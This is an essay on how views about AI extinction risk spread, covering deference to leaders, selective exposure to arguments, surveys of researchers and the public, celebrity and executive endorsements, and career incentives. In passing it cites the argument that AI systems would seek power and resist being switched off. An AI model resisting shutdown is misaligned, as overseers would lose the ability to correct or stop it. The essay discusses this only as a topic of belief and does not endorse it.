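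These results support Clarke's suspicion that a few people have a lot of influence, but they also suggest that many forum users rely partly on their own assessment. Both conclusions are uncertain because anyone could answer, and people who had worked out their own forecast may have been more eager to respond. Forum users also admire independent thinking, which might make them reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they lack a view of their own. One commenter said forecasts by Cotra and Kokotajlo affected his thinking even when he believed he had his own view.

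The survey asked about timelines, and someone can defer to Cotra on when AI will arrive without deferring to anyone on whether it will be dangerous. No large survey appears to have asked people the reasons for their estimates of existential risk, and the evidence on that question is mostly personal accounts.

One forum user asked many effective altruists who worked on AI risk, or were interested in it, why they considered it so important. One of the first reasons they gave was that "a lot of smart people" were very worried. Another user replied that such deference mattered less for engineers, or for people who donate part of their salary, than for researchers who decide what the field should work on. Joey (2022) reports in *Deference Culture in EA* that he often meets highly involved effective altruists who have not personally investigated which cause to work on or which career to choose.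 He traces this partly to the movement's early reliance on organisations that evaluate charities full-time so that donors do not have to.

Others have seen less deference. One person who had tried to do good effectively for more than a decade before discovering the movement said he had noticed little, except among students and recent graduates who were too attached to the idea of working for its organisations. Each of these accounts is one person's impression and probably depends on whom that person has met.

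A commenter on Clarke's post says that when he read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, the argument about dangerous AI made sense to him, but he was mostly deferring to Yudkowsky because he thought Yudkowsky was much smarter. He may have understood every step of the argument and still relied on Yudkowsky for confidence that no important step was missing.

In 2018, more than a dozen people told another commenter that AI would soon reach a certain level of capability, though he no longer remembers which level. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to some of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The people who first told him had passed on roughly one opinion, but the prediction came true about a year later.

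The longest personal account comes from a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in computer science and about five years of experience in machine learning. She helped organise effective altruism groups there and spent much of 2021 and 2022 trying to decide what she thought about AI risk. She read two well-known books and took an introductory course but was still undecided. The answer mattered so much to her that she found it hard to think clearly. Either most of her colleagues and teachers were wrong about the risk, or the movement she belonged to had made an enormous mistake and she might want to leave it.

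She also noticed that she behaved differently in discussions of AI safety. She used the right vocabulary, cited what she had read and sounded more certain than she was. Someone who met her in one could easily have counted her as another informed person who was worried. This suggests that groups may overestimate how many of their members agree, even if nobody lies.

But her account also includes evidence against deference as a general explanation. When she asked friends what had convinced them, they most often said that they had always considered the subject important and had started reading for that reason. People may forget who first interested them in a subject, but if most of her friends had adopted the view from someone they admired, we might expect more of them to have mentioned that person.

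### Arguments also pass through a filter

Someone who examines an argument and finds it convincing is not deferring, but the arguments they examine may be an unrepresentative selection. The forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that arguments go through a selection process before anyone hears them. A commenter on Clarke's post suggests asking whether the person presenting an argument would mention the counterarguments, and how you came to be talking to that person.

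Suppose there are ten arguments that AI is dangerous and ten equally strong arguments that it is not. Each argument for danger multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts with a 10% estimate that AI is dangerous and considers all twenty will stay at 10%. If she hears six arguments for danger and only one against, her estimate rises to 46%, even if she assesses all seven correctly and trusts nobody's conclusion.

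People who find the case for concern convincing write books about it and design courses for newcomers, while those who find it weak usually return to their own work without publishing a careful objection. The published case for concern can then become longer and better than the published case against it, even if equally good objections exist and nobody is hiding them.

A listener may also hear mostly from people who accepted the argument. Five independent advisers raised her estimate from 1% to 71%. If five others had independently examined the question and remained unconcerned, all ten opinions should have raised it to only about 7%. She could easily miss the unconvinced five, because they have little reason to attend a meeting or write an essay about a danger they do not believe in.

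The filter can also work in the opposite direction. A student in a laboratory where nobody takes the subject seriously may know the case for concern only from jokes about killer robots. She will find that version easy to reject, and may sincerely think she has considered the matter herself.

People can also make their own assessments but draw on the same source. The Finnish data scientist asked people on her course who already had a machine-learning background what had convinced them. All three who answered named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If the book contains a mistake that all three missed, their agreement is less informative than it looks. Readers of the same book can still reach different conclusions, and it made her less concerned because she found parts of it very strange.

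Choosing which arguments to show someone does not make those arguments invalid. A reader who can check every step of a mathematical proof does not need to know who chose to show it to her. But estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe requires weighing many uncertain considerations, and a missing one can change the estimate considerably. Reading the best critics helps, but it can't fully solve the problem if few people have spent time developing the criticism.

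### Do the estimates of AI safety leaders look copied?

If people in AI safety mostly copied one leader, their estimates of the risk should be similar, but one survey found a wide range. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, surveyed people who were going to attend. Among the 59 respondents in the published results, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

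This is a wide range for a small group of people with similar interests. It shows that they did not all repeat the same number, and suggests at least some independence.

But the range is compatible with a lot of partial deference. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. If people's own assessments ranged from 5% to 75%, and each person averaged their assessment with a leader's estimate of 25%, their final answers would range from 15% to 50%, almost exactly the middle half of the survey. Nine respondents answered 70% or more. They must have given this leader less than half the weight, because with equal weights even someone certain of catastrophe would have answered only 62.5%. They may have followed a more pessimistic leader instead.

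Someone may also accept that AI is the world's most serious problem because people she respects think so, and make up a percentage only when answering a survey. Estimates would then vary widely even though the belief came from one source. Some of the spread also came from the survey's wording, since some respondents thought that people could lose power permanently without the future being bad.

The lack of answers below 5% is weak evidence of copying, because people who consider the risk negligible seldom become leaders in AI safety. One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook. He estimated that they represented roughly 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that it was fair for such an event to select people who worry about existential risk, but others replied that several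 groups within the field were poorly represented.

The same critic suspected that deference had influenced the respondents' priorities. Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. He pointed out that prominent members had promoted this view in memos on the reading list. The organiser, who did not have the full data, replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Comparing the answers of people who had and had not read the memos would help show whether the memos influenced them.

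On average, respondents slightly favoured spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). This is hard to explain if they simply followed early leaders such as Yudkowsky, who warned mainly about misaligned AI. They may have been following newer leaders, or thinking for themselves about which problems receive too little money.

Respondents agreed more closely on timelines. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People may have copied a few well-known forecasts, as the 2022 survey of forum users suggests, or they may have drawn similar conclusions from the same recent progress. A survey can separate these explanations only if respondents are asked what they based their answers on.

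An earlier survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), also found wide disagreement. Bensinger contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Two questions asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, one because humanity did too little technical safety research and the other because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30% respectively, and individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. The results are not directly comparable with those from 2026, because these questions also cover outcomes far less severe than extinction.

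Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would answer more than 10% to a question similar to the first. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did. Opinions may have changed in the meantime, but if everyone in this small field had been repeating one well-known estimate, an insider should have been able to predict the answers better.

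### Reporting two estimates

There are good reasons to defer, even for people who care a great deal about AI risk. An engineer who spends a year forming her own assessment has a year less to do useful work, and her assessment may still be worse than that of someone who has studied the question for ten years. If everyone in the field had to settle every question personally, specialisation would be impossible. People making a decision should use everything they know, including what better-informed people think.

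This causes a problem when they pass this final belief on as if it were their own assessment. Suppose a well-known forecaster says 40%. Maria's own assessment is 10%, but she gives the forecaster's view equal weight and says 25%. Tom's own assessment is also 10%. He hears 40% and 25%, averages them to get 32.5%, then averages that with his own 10% and says about 21%. A listener who averages the three statements gets 29%, while the three people's own assessments average only 20%. The forecaster has influenced the listener directly, once through Maria, and twice through Tom, who heard both the forecaster and Maria.

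Some people therefore propose reporting the two estimates separately. Maria would say, "10% on my own assessment, 25% after taking the forecaster into account". Tom could then use her 10% and count the forecaster's view only once, and Maria could still act on her 25%. Clarke's simpler proposal is that people say whom they defer to and how. Someone might say that she trusts Cotra's forecast because Cotra seems to have thought most about the question, or that she has no view and does not know whom to trust.

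In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck (2020) suggests that people keep track of which steps of an argument they have taken on faith. Someone might have worked through why an AI system would resist being switched off but rely on others' estimates of how soon such a system will exist. By keeping track, she would know which part of her belief to reconsider if those people changed their minds. This is often more useful than classifying the whole belief as independent or borrowed.

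The two estimates are hard to keep apart. Maria may no longer know what she thought before she heard "40%", and her own estimate may have drifted towards it over several years of conversation. One commenter on Clarke's post warns that people often accept an impressive speaker's technical reasons and think they are judging the reasons when they are really deferring to the speaker. Reporting both estimates would still give listeners more information than a single percentage, though it cannot correct for arguments Maria never heard.

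### Sceptics who defer

The same arithmetic applies to people who are not concerned. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30% and divides her odds by 3 for each independent expert who dismisses it. Five such experts should lower her estimate to about 0.2%. If all five are repeating LeCun, they count as one expert, and her estimate should fall only to 12.5%. An engineer who says nobody sensible in his department worries about extinction should ask how many of his colleagues have looked into it. If five of fifty have, he has at most five independent, informed opinions, and fewer if those five talked to one another.

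AI researchers who don't discuss AI risk may not have rejected the idea. In Gates's interviews with AI researchers in 2022, more than half of those asked had never heard of AI alignment. A newcomer who sees that almost nobody in a laboratory discusses the subject may conclude that experts have examined and dismissed it, when most of them have never considered it. If she then stays silent too, she helps give the next newcomer the same impression.

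The Finnish account shows how easily scepticism can spread through deference. As a student, its author thought that people who worried about AI taking over did not understand the technology. Her professors, whom she respected, emphasised other dangers such as bias and surveillance. Years later, a member of her effective altruism group told her that he had become less worried about AI because she knew the subject and did not seem to think the risk was important. She had no settled opinion at the time, but he had taken her uncertainty as an expert's dismissal, even though he also knew another expert who was very worried.

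A popular online course from her university taught that a superintelligent system would probably understand that people do not want it to turn the whole planet into a paperclip factory. She eventually decided this was a poor argument, but many students presumably accepted it because it came from a university. Thousands of sceptics could have learned it there, and their agreement would add no evidence beyond the opinion of whoever wrote the course.

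Some people treat an opponent's opinion as evidence for the opposite view. A commenter on Clarke's post calls this "anti-deference" and gives the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI. People in AI safety who don't take Marcus seriously may react to his doubts by becoming more confident that AGI is near. Sceptics could react to Yudkowsky in the same way. This is rarely justified, because someone's claim is evidence for the opposite view only if they are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, and this applies to few people.

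Many sceptics have their own reasons, and those Gates interviewed could raise objections on the spot. But someone who can give an objection may not have worked it out alone, just as a concerned person who can explain instrumental convergence may have learned it from a friend.

We can't conclude from the published accounts that concerned people defer more than sceptics. Effective altruists encourage one another to write about how they formed their beliefs, including the embarrassing parts. An engineer who dismissed AI risk because his supervisor laughed at it has little reason to write about that.

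## Endorsement by prominent people and the cost of voicing concern

A warning about AI from a famous scientist or executive can affect people in three ways. It can give them evidence, since a well-informed person is less likely to warn about an imaginary danger. It can draw their attention to a subject they had never considered. It can also make a view safe to state, so that people who already held it say so openly. All three increase public discussion of AI risk, so they are easy to confuse. The best-known endorsement is a statement that many leading AI researchers and executives signed in May 2023. Surveys show little sign that it changed what researchers privately believed.

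### Why a worried researcher might keep quiet

Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, argued in mid-2022 that machine-learning researchers who become worried rarely tell their colleagues. He thought they were afraid of sounding weird, and that colleagues might take the warning as an attack on their field. Scientists are also not used to discussing where a technology will lead in several decades, let alone holding back research because of it. He considered money only a small part of the explanation, because researchers could say much more about the subject without risking their jobs.

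He also noticed that researchers want AI to sound powerful, which makes their work seem important, but also want to sound serious, which means avoiding anything that resembles science fiction. In his view, they escape this conflict by arguing about whether "AGI" is the right word, talking vaguely about curing cancer, or placing the dramatic consequences in a distant future. None of this requires them to consider how likely a catastrophe is.

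A researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab gave a similar account. Mentioning the dangers of AGI there, even over lunch, was a faux pas because it distracted people, implied that the work they cared about was harmful, and made the speaker look like a member of an odd internet subculture with suspect politics. The researcher thought that engineers mostly take up the ethical problems their community rewards them for addressing, such as fairness, so better arguments about extinction would achieve little until the subject became respectable.

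The field's history of hype ending in disappointment, repeated several times, may explain some of the embarrassment. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 essay in New Scientist, Krueger argues that by 2012 these disappointments had led most researchers to concentrate on narrower tasks, such as autonomous driving, and to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When people outside the field began to worry about extinction, he argues, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant.

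Krueger already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being switched off, but at first he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying about it. After ten years in the field, he had come to believe that the main reasons were cultural and historical, and that many of his colleagues did not know the arguments.

Bensinger and Krueger both think the risk is serious, and their explanation is convenient for them because it means silence in the field does not count against their view. Many researchers may say nothing about extinction because they do not expect it. One reader of Bensinger's account, who worked in high-frequency trading, found the existing arguments for the risk weak. He suspected that effective altruists accept them so widely because people already convinced are the most interested in discussing them.

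There is better evidence that voicing concern can damage a researcher's reputation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of researchers attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, and only 16% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". Such colleagues may think that a researcher who voices concern does not understand her own subject. But some respondents were probably thinking of journalists or the public, and might react differently to a colleague.

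In the same survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes such as extinction a probability of at least 5%. AI Impacts did not ask everyone both questions, but if both shares hold for the whole sample, at least one researcher in eight gave such an estimate and also thought that other people's concern came largely from misunderstanding. These views are compatible, since someone can fear a disaster for technical reasons and still find most newspaper articles about it silly. But two researchers who hold both views could each wrongly assume that the other would dismiss their concern.

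### Do researchers misjudge their colleagues?

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. It usually arises because people infer private opinions from public behaviour. Suppose a third of a department is worried about AI but nobody mentions it. Each worried person may conclude that she is the only one and stay silent, which misleads the others in the same way.

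Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, tested for such mistakes in natural language processing (NLP). In May and June 2022, at about the time Bensinger was writing, they asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, then asked them to predict how many of their peers would agree. The results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

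| Statement, in shortened form | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
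| Most research published in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |

On average, respondents predicted almost exactly how many of their colleagues found a catastrophe plausible. If worried researchers had been hiding their views successfully, the predictions should have been too low. The method can detect mistaken beliefs about colleagues, since respondents thought that faith in scaling was nearly three times as common as it was. They also underestimated how many of their peers considered most of the field's research dubious, which is what we would expect if critics keep quiet.

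The average guess can be accurate even when many individual guesses are wrong. Respondents predicted agreement by choosing one of five bands, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of those bands. If a third of respondents had chosen 0–20%, a third 20–40% and a third 60–80%, the average would have been 37%. Had the true figure also been 37%, two thirds of respondents would still have been wrong. A question about government regulation produced a similar result. The average prediction of 35% was fairly close to the true 41%, but 31% of respondents had expected fewer than a fifth of their peers to agree.

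Across the survey, Michael and colleagues found that predictions were typically off by about 20 percentage points, and people who were completely confident in their predictions did worst. Part of this error comes from the width of the bands. Still, some worried researchers could easily have believed that hardly anyone shared their view, even though the field as a whole correctly judged how common it was.

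The results are evidence against widespread pluralistic ignorance about catastrophic risk, but they show much less about stigma. Respondents predicted how their peers would answer an anonymous survey, but nobody asked them how those peers would react to a conversation about extinction. A researcher who knows that a third of her colleagues find a catastrophe plausible may still be reluctant to mention it, because the other two thirds might think less of her and the worried third might prefer to talk about something else.

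The 36% also doesn't measure how many researchers accepted the foundational arguments. "Plausible" can mean anything from barely possible to quite likely, and a missile launch caused by faulty software would count as a catastrophe even if the software had no goals of its own. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. Michael and colleagues think answers may partly signal which camp people identify with, a problem that anonymity does not fully solve.

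Americans did not underestimate one another's concern about extinction either. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults and weighted the results to represent the United States population. It estimated that 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. Respondents guessed, on average, that 18% of others held this view, and the median guess was 13%. Some may have been too embarrassed to admit their own concern but willing to attribute it to others. They may also have guessed too high, as people often do when the true figure is small.

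### More public concern without more private concern

An endorsement could greatly increase the number of people who speak publicly without changing anyone's private opinion. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers in a field are worried. Four of them talk about it whatever others do. Another six will join in once at least ten people seem to be speaking, and the remaining thirty once at least fifteen do. Since only four people are speaking, nobody else joins.

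Now suppose a famous scientist voices the same concern, and the researchers count this as six colleagues speaking. The six who were waiting for ten people to speak now join, bringing the apparent total to sixteen, so the other thirty also join. The number of researchers speaking publicly rises from four to forty, but an anonymous survey would have found forty worried researchers both before and after. A journalist who counted public warnings would wrongly conclude that concern had increased tenfold.

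The effect of an endorsement depends on how many people are already close to speaking out. If the thirty most cautious researchers had needed to see twenty colleagues speak out first, the same endorsement would have added only six voices. Two equally prominent warnings can therefore have very different effects, and the later one may get credit for a change that earlier ones made possible.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that national security specialists, including current and former officials, strongly agreed in an anonymous survey that mandatory regulation of AI is necessary, but that this agreement had not led to broad public calls for it. Among the 42 people who answered the section on cybersecurity, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI.

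Stigma is only one possible reason for the difference. Serving officials often cannot campaign for new laws, and retired officials may not want to. Someone can also support rules against AI-assisted hacking while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. The survey did find wider concern, since 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million or more people by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, funded the work.

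### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom's book

The first endorsements to reach a large audience came in 2014. That spring, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in a newspaper article that success in creating AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015, Bill Gates said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

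Bensinger, who was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, remembers that Hawking's article had almost no effect and that Musk's comments had a huge one. If he is right, the difference probably had little to do with evidence. Neither man was an AI researcher, but Hawking had a far greater scientific reputation, and one of his co-authors, Stuart Russell, was a leading expert on AI. More likely, Musk drew more attention, or people in the technology industry felt safer repeating what he had said.

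A commenter who discussed this with Bensinger pointed out that Musk was responding to Bostrom's book. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had set out the argument over several hundred pages, and a university press had published it. Without the book, Musk might have had nothing to recommend, and journalists would have had less reason to take him seriously. But most people who heard about the book because of Musk would probably never have opened it otherwise. If each needed the other, it makes little sense to ask which deserves the credit.

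The AI Impacts surveys began in 2016, so they cannot show whether researchers' views changed in 2014 and 2015. In 2022, a larger share of respondents than in 2016 wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The endorsements may have contributed to this, but AI had also improved greatly, and a researcher who had never heard of Bostrom could have wanted more safety work after seeing what language models could do.

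### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no argument, so any evidence it provided came from who had signed it. Worried researchers could also cite it when accused of believing in science fiction.

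Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the statement on 2 and 3 June. The table compares the result with two polls from earlier that spring.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, before the statement | Concern that AI might end the human race | 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Whether AI will cause extinction | At least moderately likely within 10 years: 9%; within 50 years: 22% |
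| Rethink Priorities, June | The statement itself | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |

Someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it, just as people support fire brigades without expecting their own house to burn down. The gap between the 22% and the 59% therefore doesn't show that the signatories persuaded more than a third of the country. The June poll shows that a majority accepted the statement when they read it, but these polls don't show how many would have agreed with it a month earlier.

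The April results also suggest that people may agree that a problem should be a global priority without worrying much about it. About 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about the effects of AI in their daily lives. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the reasons opponents gave. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted other risks from AI. Many thought other threats were more urgent, and 8.8% said people would keep AI under control. These are objections to the claim or to its priority, and endorsement by Hinton and Bengio would not answer them for someone who had thought about the subject. However, people who hold a view because everyone around them does can invent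 respectable reasons for it afterwards.

Researchers' answers to the AI Impacts question about extinction hardly changed between 2022 and late 2023. Although only 149 people answered it in 2022, the mean is unlikely to have risen by more than about four percentage points. On a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose only slightly.

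This is roughly what we would expect if the statement made concern safer to express without persuading many researchers. It could still have persuaded some people while other events reassured others. Between the surveys, OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and Hinton left Google, so any change would have been hard to attribute to the statement. The median rose to 10% by December 2024, but that was eighteen months later, and AI systems had become considerably more capable.

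The number of signatures is also weak evidence that people had been afraid to speak, because a researcher who would have signed such a statement in 2019 had none to sign. Measuring the change in willingness would require offering comparable researchers the same statement before and after a prominent endorsement, with some asked to sign publicly and others to answer anonymously. If fear was the obstacle, the gap between public and anonymous support should shrink after the endorsement.

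The statement may not even have attracted lasting public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that internet searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low after the statement, the letter calling for a pause, and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of people who had been talking to chatbots. In various polls, the share of people who said they were concerned about losing control of AI held steady at about 60%.

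They also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. The team includes professional campaigners who recommend mobilising the public around everyday harms, a strategy the finding supports. But their data concern what motivates people to act, and someone may believe a warning about extinction yet do nothing because she can't think of anything to do about it.

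Margaret Mitchell and others have worried that attention to extinction distracts people from present harms. This does not seem to happen in experiments. Huber reports for the University of Zurich that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained aware of existing dangers.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then looked at a news item and estimated it again. The items included a video of Musk giving what its title called his last warning, and a CNN video about Hawking's views. Each of the ten surveys had 50 participants. The surveys did not keep the words of a warning the same and change only the name, so they cannot show whether a famous name makes an AI warning more convincing.

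The videos differed in argument, length and tone as well as speaker, so a larger effect from one would not show that people trusted its speaker more. The groups were also so small that if half of one video's viewers raised their estimates, the share for another video would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Another difficulty is that *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* measures awareness by counting the people whose estimates rose, ignoring those whose estimates fell. Suppose 50 people with only a vague idea of the risk watch an irrelevant video, and afterwards 15 give a slightly higher number, 15 a slightly lower one and 20 the same. The average has not changed, but by this measure the video raised awareness in 30% of them. A control group that watched something unrelated to AI would show how many people change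 their answers anyway.

Polls on the proposed pause in AI development come a little closer to testing the effect of endorsement. In spring 2023, YouGov worded its question three ways. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, and another included a short statement of opposition. Support was between 58% and 61% in all three, so mentioning the signatories made a difference of at most three percentage points.

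Rethink Priorities then asked a more cautious question, telling respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed and presenting the view of others who opposed a pause. Support was 51%. Hearing that experts disagree may have reduced support, but the two organisations also recruited respondents differently. Because all these questions mentioned technology leaders, they cannot show how many people would have supported a pause if no one prominent had proposed it.

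A proper experiment on endorsement would not be very expensive. Researchers could show all participants the same paragraph about AI systems resisting shutdown and attribute it to a Turing Award winner, to the head of an AI company or to nobody. If people's estimates of the risk had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people per version would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference between two versions. A 2025 experiment on AI's environmental impact used a similar design with 2,142 Americans, who read positive or negative information from either a scientist or a journalist. But people may react differently to a warning about extinction, which they cannot compare with something familiar like an electricity bill.

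The most influential messenger may not be famous. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on elections since the 1940s, which found that voters were influenced mainly by personal contact with respected members of their own communities. If AI researchers are similar, a statement by Hinton could matter mostly because it gives the head of a laboratory a reason to raise the subject with her students. An experiment in which strangers read a paragraph online would not measure this effect.

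### Political parties

Political endorsements can push people in opposite directions, because voters often adopt the views of their own party's leaders and distrust the other party's leaders. In 2023, Americans did not seem divided in this way over the danger itself. Rethink Priorities found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for a pause in AI research, although Democrats were more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI. Perhaps Republicans were more comfortable with a pause than with an agency because the pause question did not mention government. Someone who generally wants less regulation can oppose a new AI agency and still be as worried about AI as the agency's supporters.

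About 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Democrats were much more likely to choose climate change, which left fewer of them to choose anything else, so this small difference probably had little to do with views on AI.

Cues from national politicians have become stronger since 2023. Donald Trump's administration has favoured rapid AI development, and in September 2026 Trump rejected calls for guardrails, claiming that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Bernie Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, cites Hinton to argue the opposite. If voters follow these cues, Republicans should become less worried than Democrats about extinction itself, and the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Repeating the April 2023 questions would be a simple test, because the two parties' answers were so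 close then.

An experiment could separate the effect of party cues from other reasons for a gap between Democrats and Republicans, but it would need a large sample. Detecting that a politician's warning moves Democrats five points more than Republicans takes about four times as many participants as detecting a five-point effect across everyone. Small studies could therefore miss a difference large enough to matter in an election.

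### Warnings from company leaders

When the head of an AI company warns about AI, people can suspect that he is advertising how powerful his product is or seeking rules that hurt his competitors. Or they can reason that no one would call his own product a threat to humanity unless he meant it. Which interpretation is better depends on how much the warning harms him compared with what he could gain.

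Suppose 80% of executives who believe AI is a serious risk would sign a short public statement saying so, and 60% of those who don't believe it would also sign, for the publicity. A listener who starts out thinking an executive is equally likely to be a believer or not should be only 57% confident that he is a believer after seeing his signature. Now suppose 20% of believers would delay a profitable product, citing the risk, compared with 2% of the others. If she instead saw him do that, she should be 91% confident. Even then, she would have learned mainly that he is sincere, and he could still be wrong about the risk.

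Some national security specialists doubt what companies tell them. In open-ended answers to the Institute for Security and Technology, they complained that policymakers depend on industry for expertise and cannot easily separate "promotional hype from technical reality". One saw an opportunity for companies to put profit above the public interest. But these comments apply as much to reassuring claims as to warnings, because an official who cannot test a model also cannot check a company's claim that it is safe.

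In September 2026, Amodei combined a warning with a commitment that could disadvantage Anthropic. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed controlling and promised that OpenAI would host evaluators too. Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote "Dario is right".

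A company risks more by admitting evaluators than by signing a one-sentence statement, because evaluators may find something embarrassing or delay a release. How much more it risks depends on what they can see and whether they can publish it. Once Altman had promised to do the same, the commitment also became easier for Anthropic to make, because its main competitor would bear a similar burden. When companies coordinate, a safety measure is easier to adopt but is weaker evidence of how worried each company is.

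Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but said his own company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. By the reasoning above, the delay could be stronger evidence of concern than another executive's agreement with an essay. But it is evidence of concern only about that model, and a company may describe a delay as a safety measure when the product was not ready.

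Any change in public opinion after Amodei's essay would be hard to attribute to him. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his own warning in the same month as the essay, and Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails within days. People who became more worried that autumn may have been reacting to what AI systems had done, in which case they would have become more worried even if no executive had spoken.

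## Funding, careers and recruitment

Researchers and engineers, like executives, may gain or lose from what they say about AI. A safety researcher may depend on a donor who fears extinction, and an engineer may own shares that will be worth a lot only if AI development continues. Careers bring like-minded people together on both sides, but there is much less evidence that they change what people believe. Jobs in AI safety can account for only a small part of the concern among AI researchers.

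### How interests can shape an honest opinion

Someone can reach a convenient conclusion without lying or misjudging any evidence, by ending the search once the evidence favours that conclusion. Suppose a student with an attractive job offer from an AI safety group wants to know whether the risk is serious enough to justify accepting. She has five articles to read, each equally likely to support or oppose taking the job. If she reads all five, there is a 50% chance that most of them will support it. If she instead stops as soon as supporting articles outnumber opposing ones, her chance of finishing with a majority in favour rises to 69%. An engineer with an offer from a company that builds AI could reassure himself in the same way.

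After a recruit takes a job in AI safety, her colleagues will mostly know the arguments that brought them there, and she will have more to lose by changing her mind. How much more depends on her other options. A programmer who stops believing in AI risk can usually find well-paid work elsewhere in the industry, while someone who has spent six years organising student groups or writing AI safety policy may have to start again. If self-interest strongly affects belief, people should change their minds less often when they have more to lose.

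### From student group to paid post

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about AI, and decides to make a career of reducing its risks. She ends up building language models at a technology company and reading safety research in her spare time.

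In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a network of fellowships, boot camps and donors that connects student groups with employers. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, runs a job board that has advertised posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government as ways to reduce existential risk.

Researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem, separate from academia, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts the number of full-time workers in AI safety in 2025 at 1,100, about 600 of them in technical roles. These figures are rough because the source is a wiki that compiles other people's estimates. The wiki also reports that 37% of the people who took a 2022 course by BlueDot, a training organisation,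 went on to work full-time in the field.

The 37% could mean the course is very persuasive, but people who enrol in an AI safety course often want to work on AI safety already. A programme with more applicants than places can also choose people who are already committed. Its graduates would then be extremely concerned even if the programme changed nobody's opinion.

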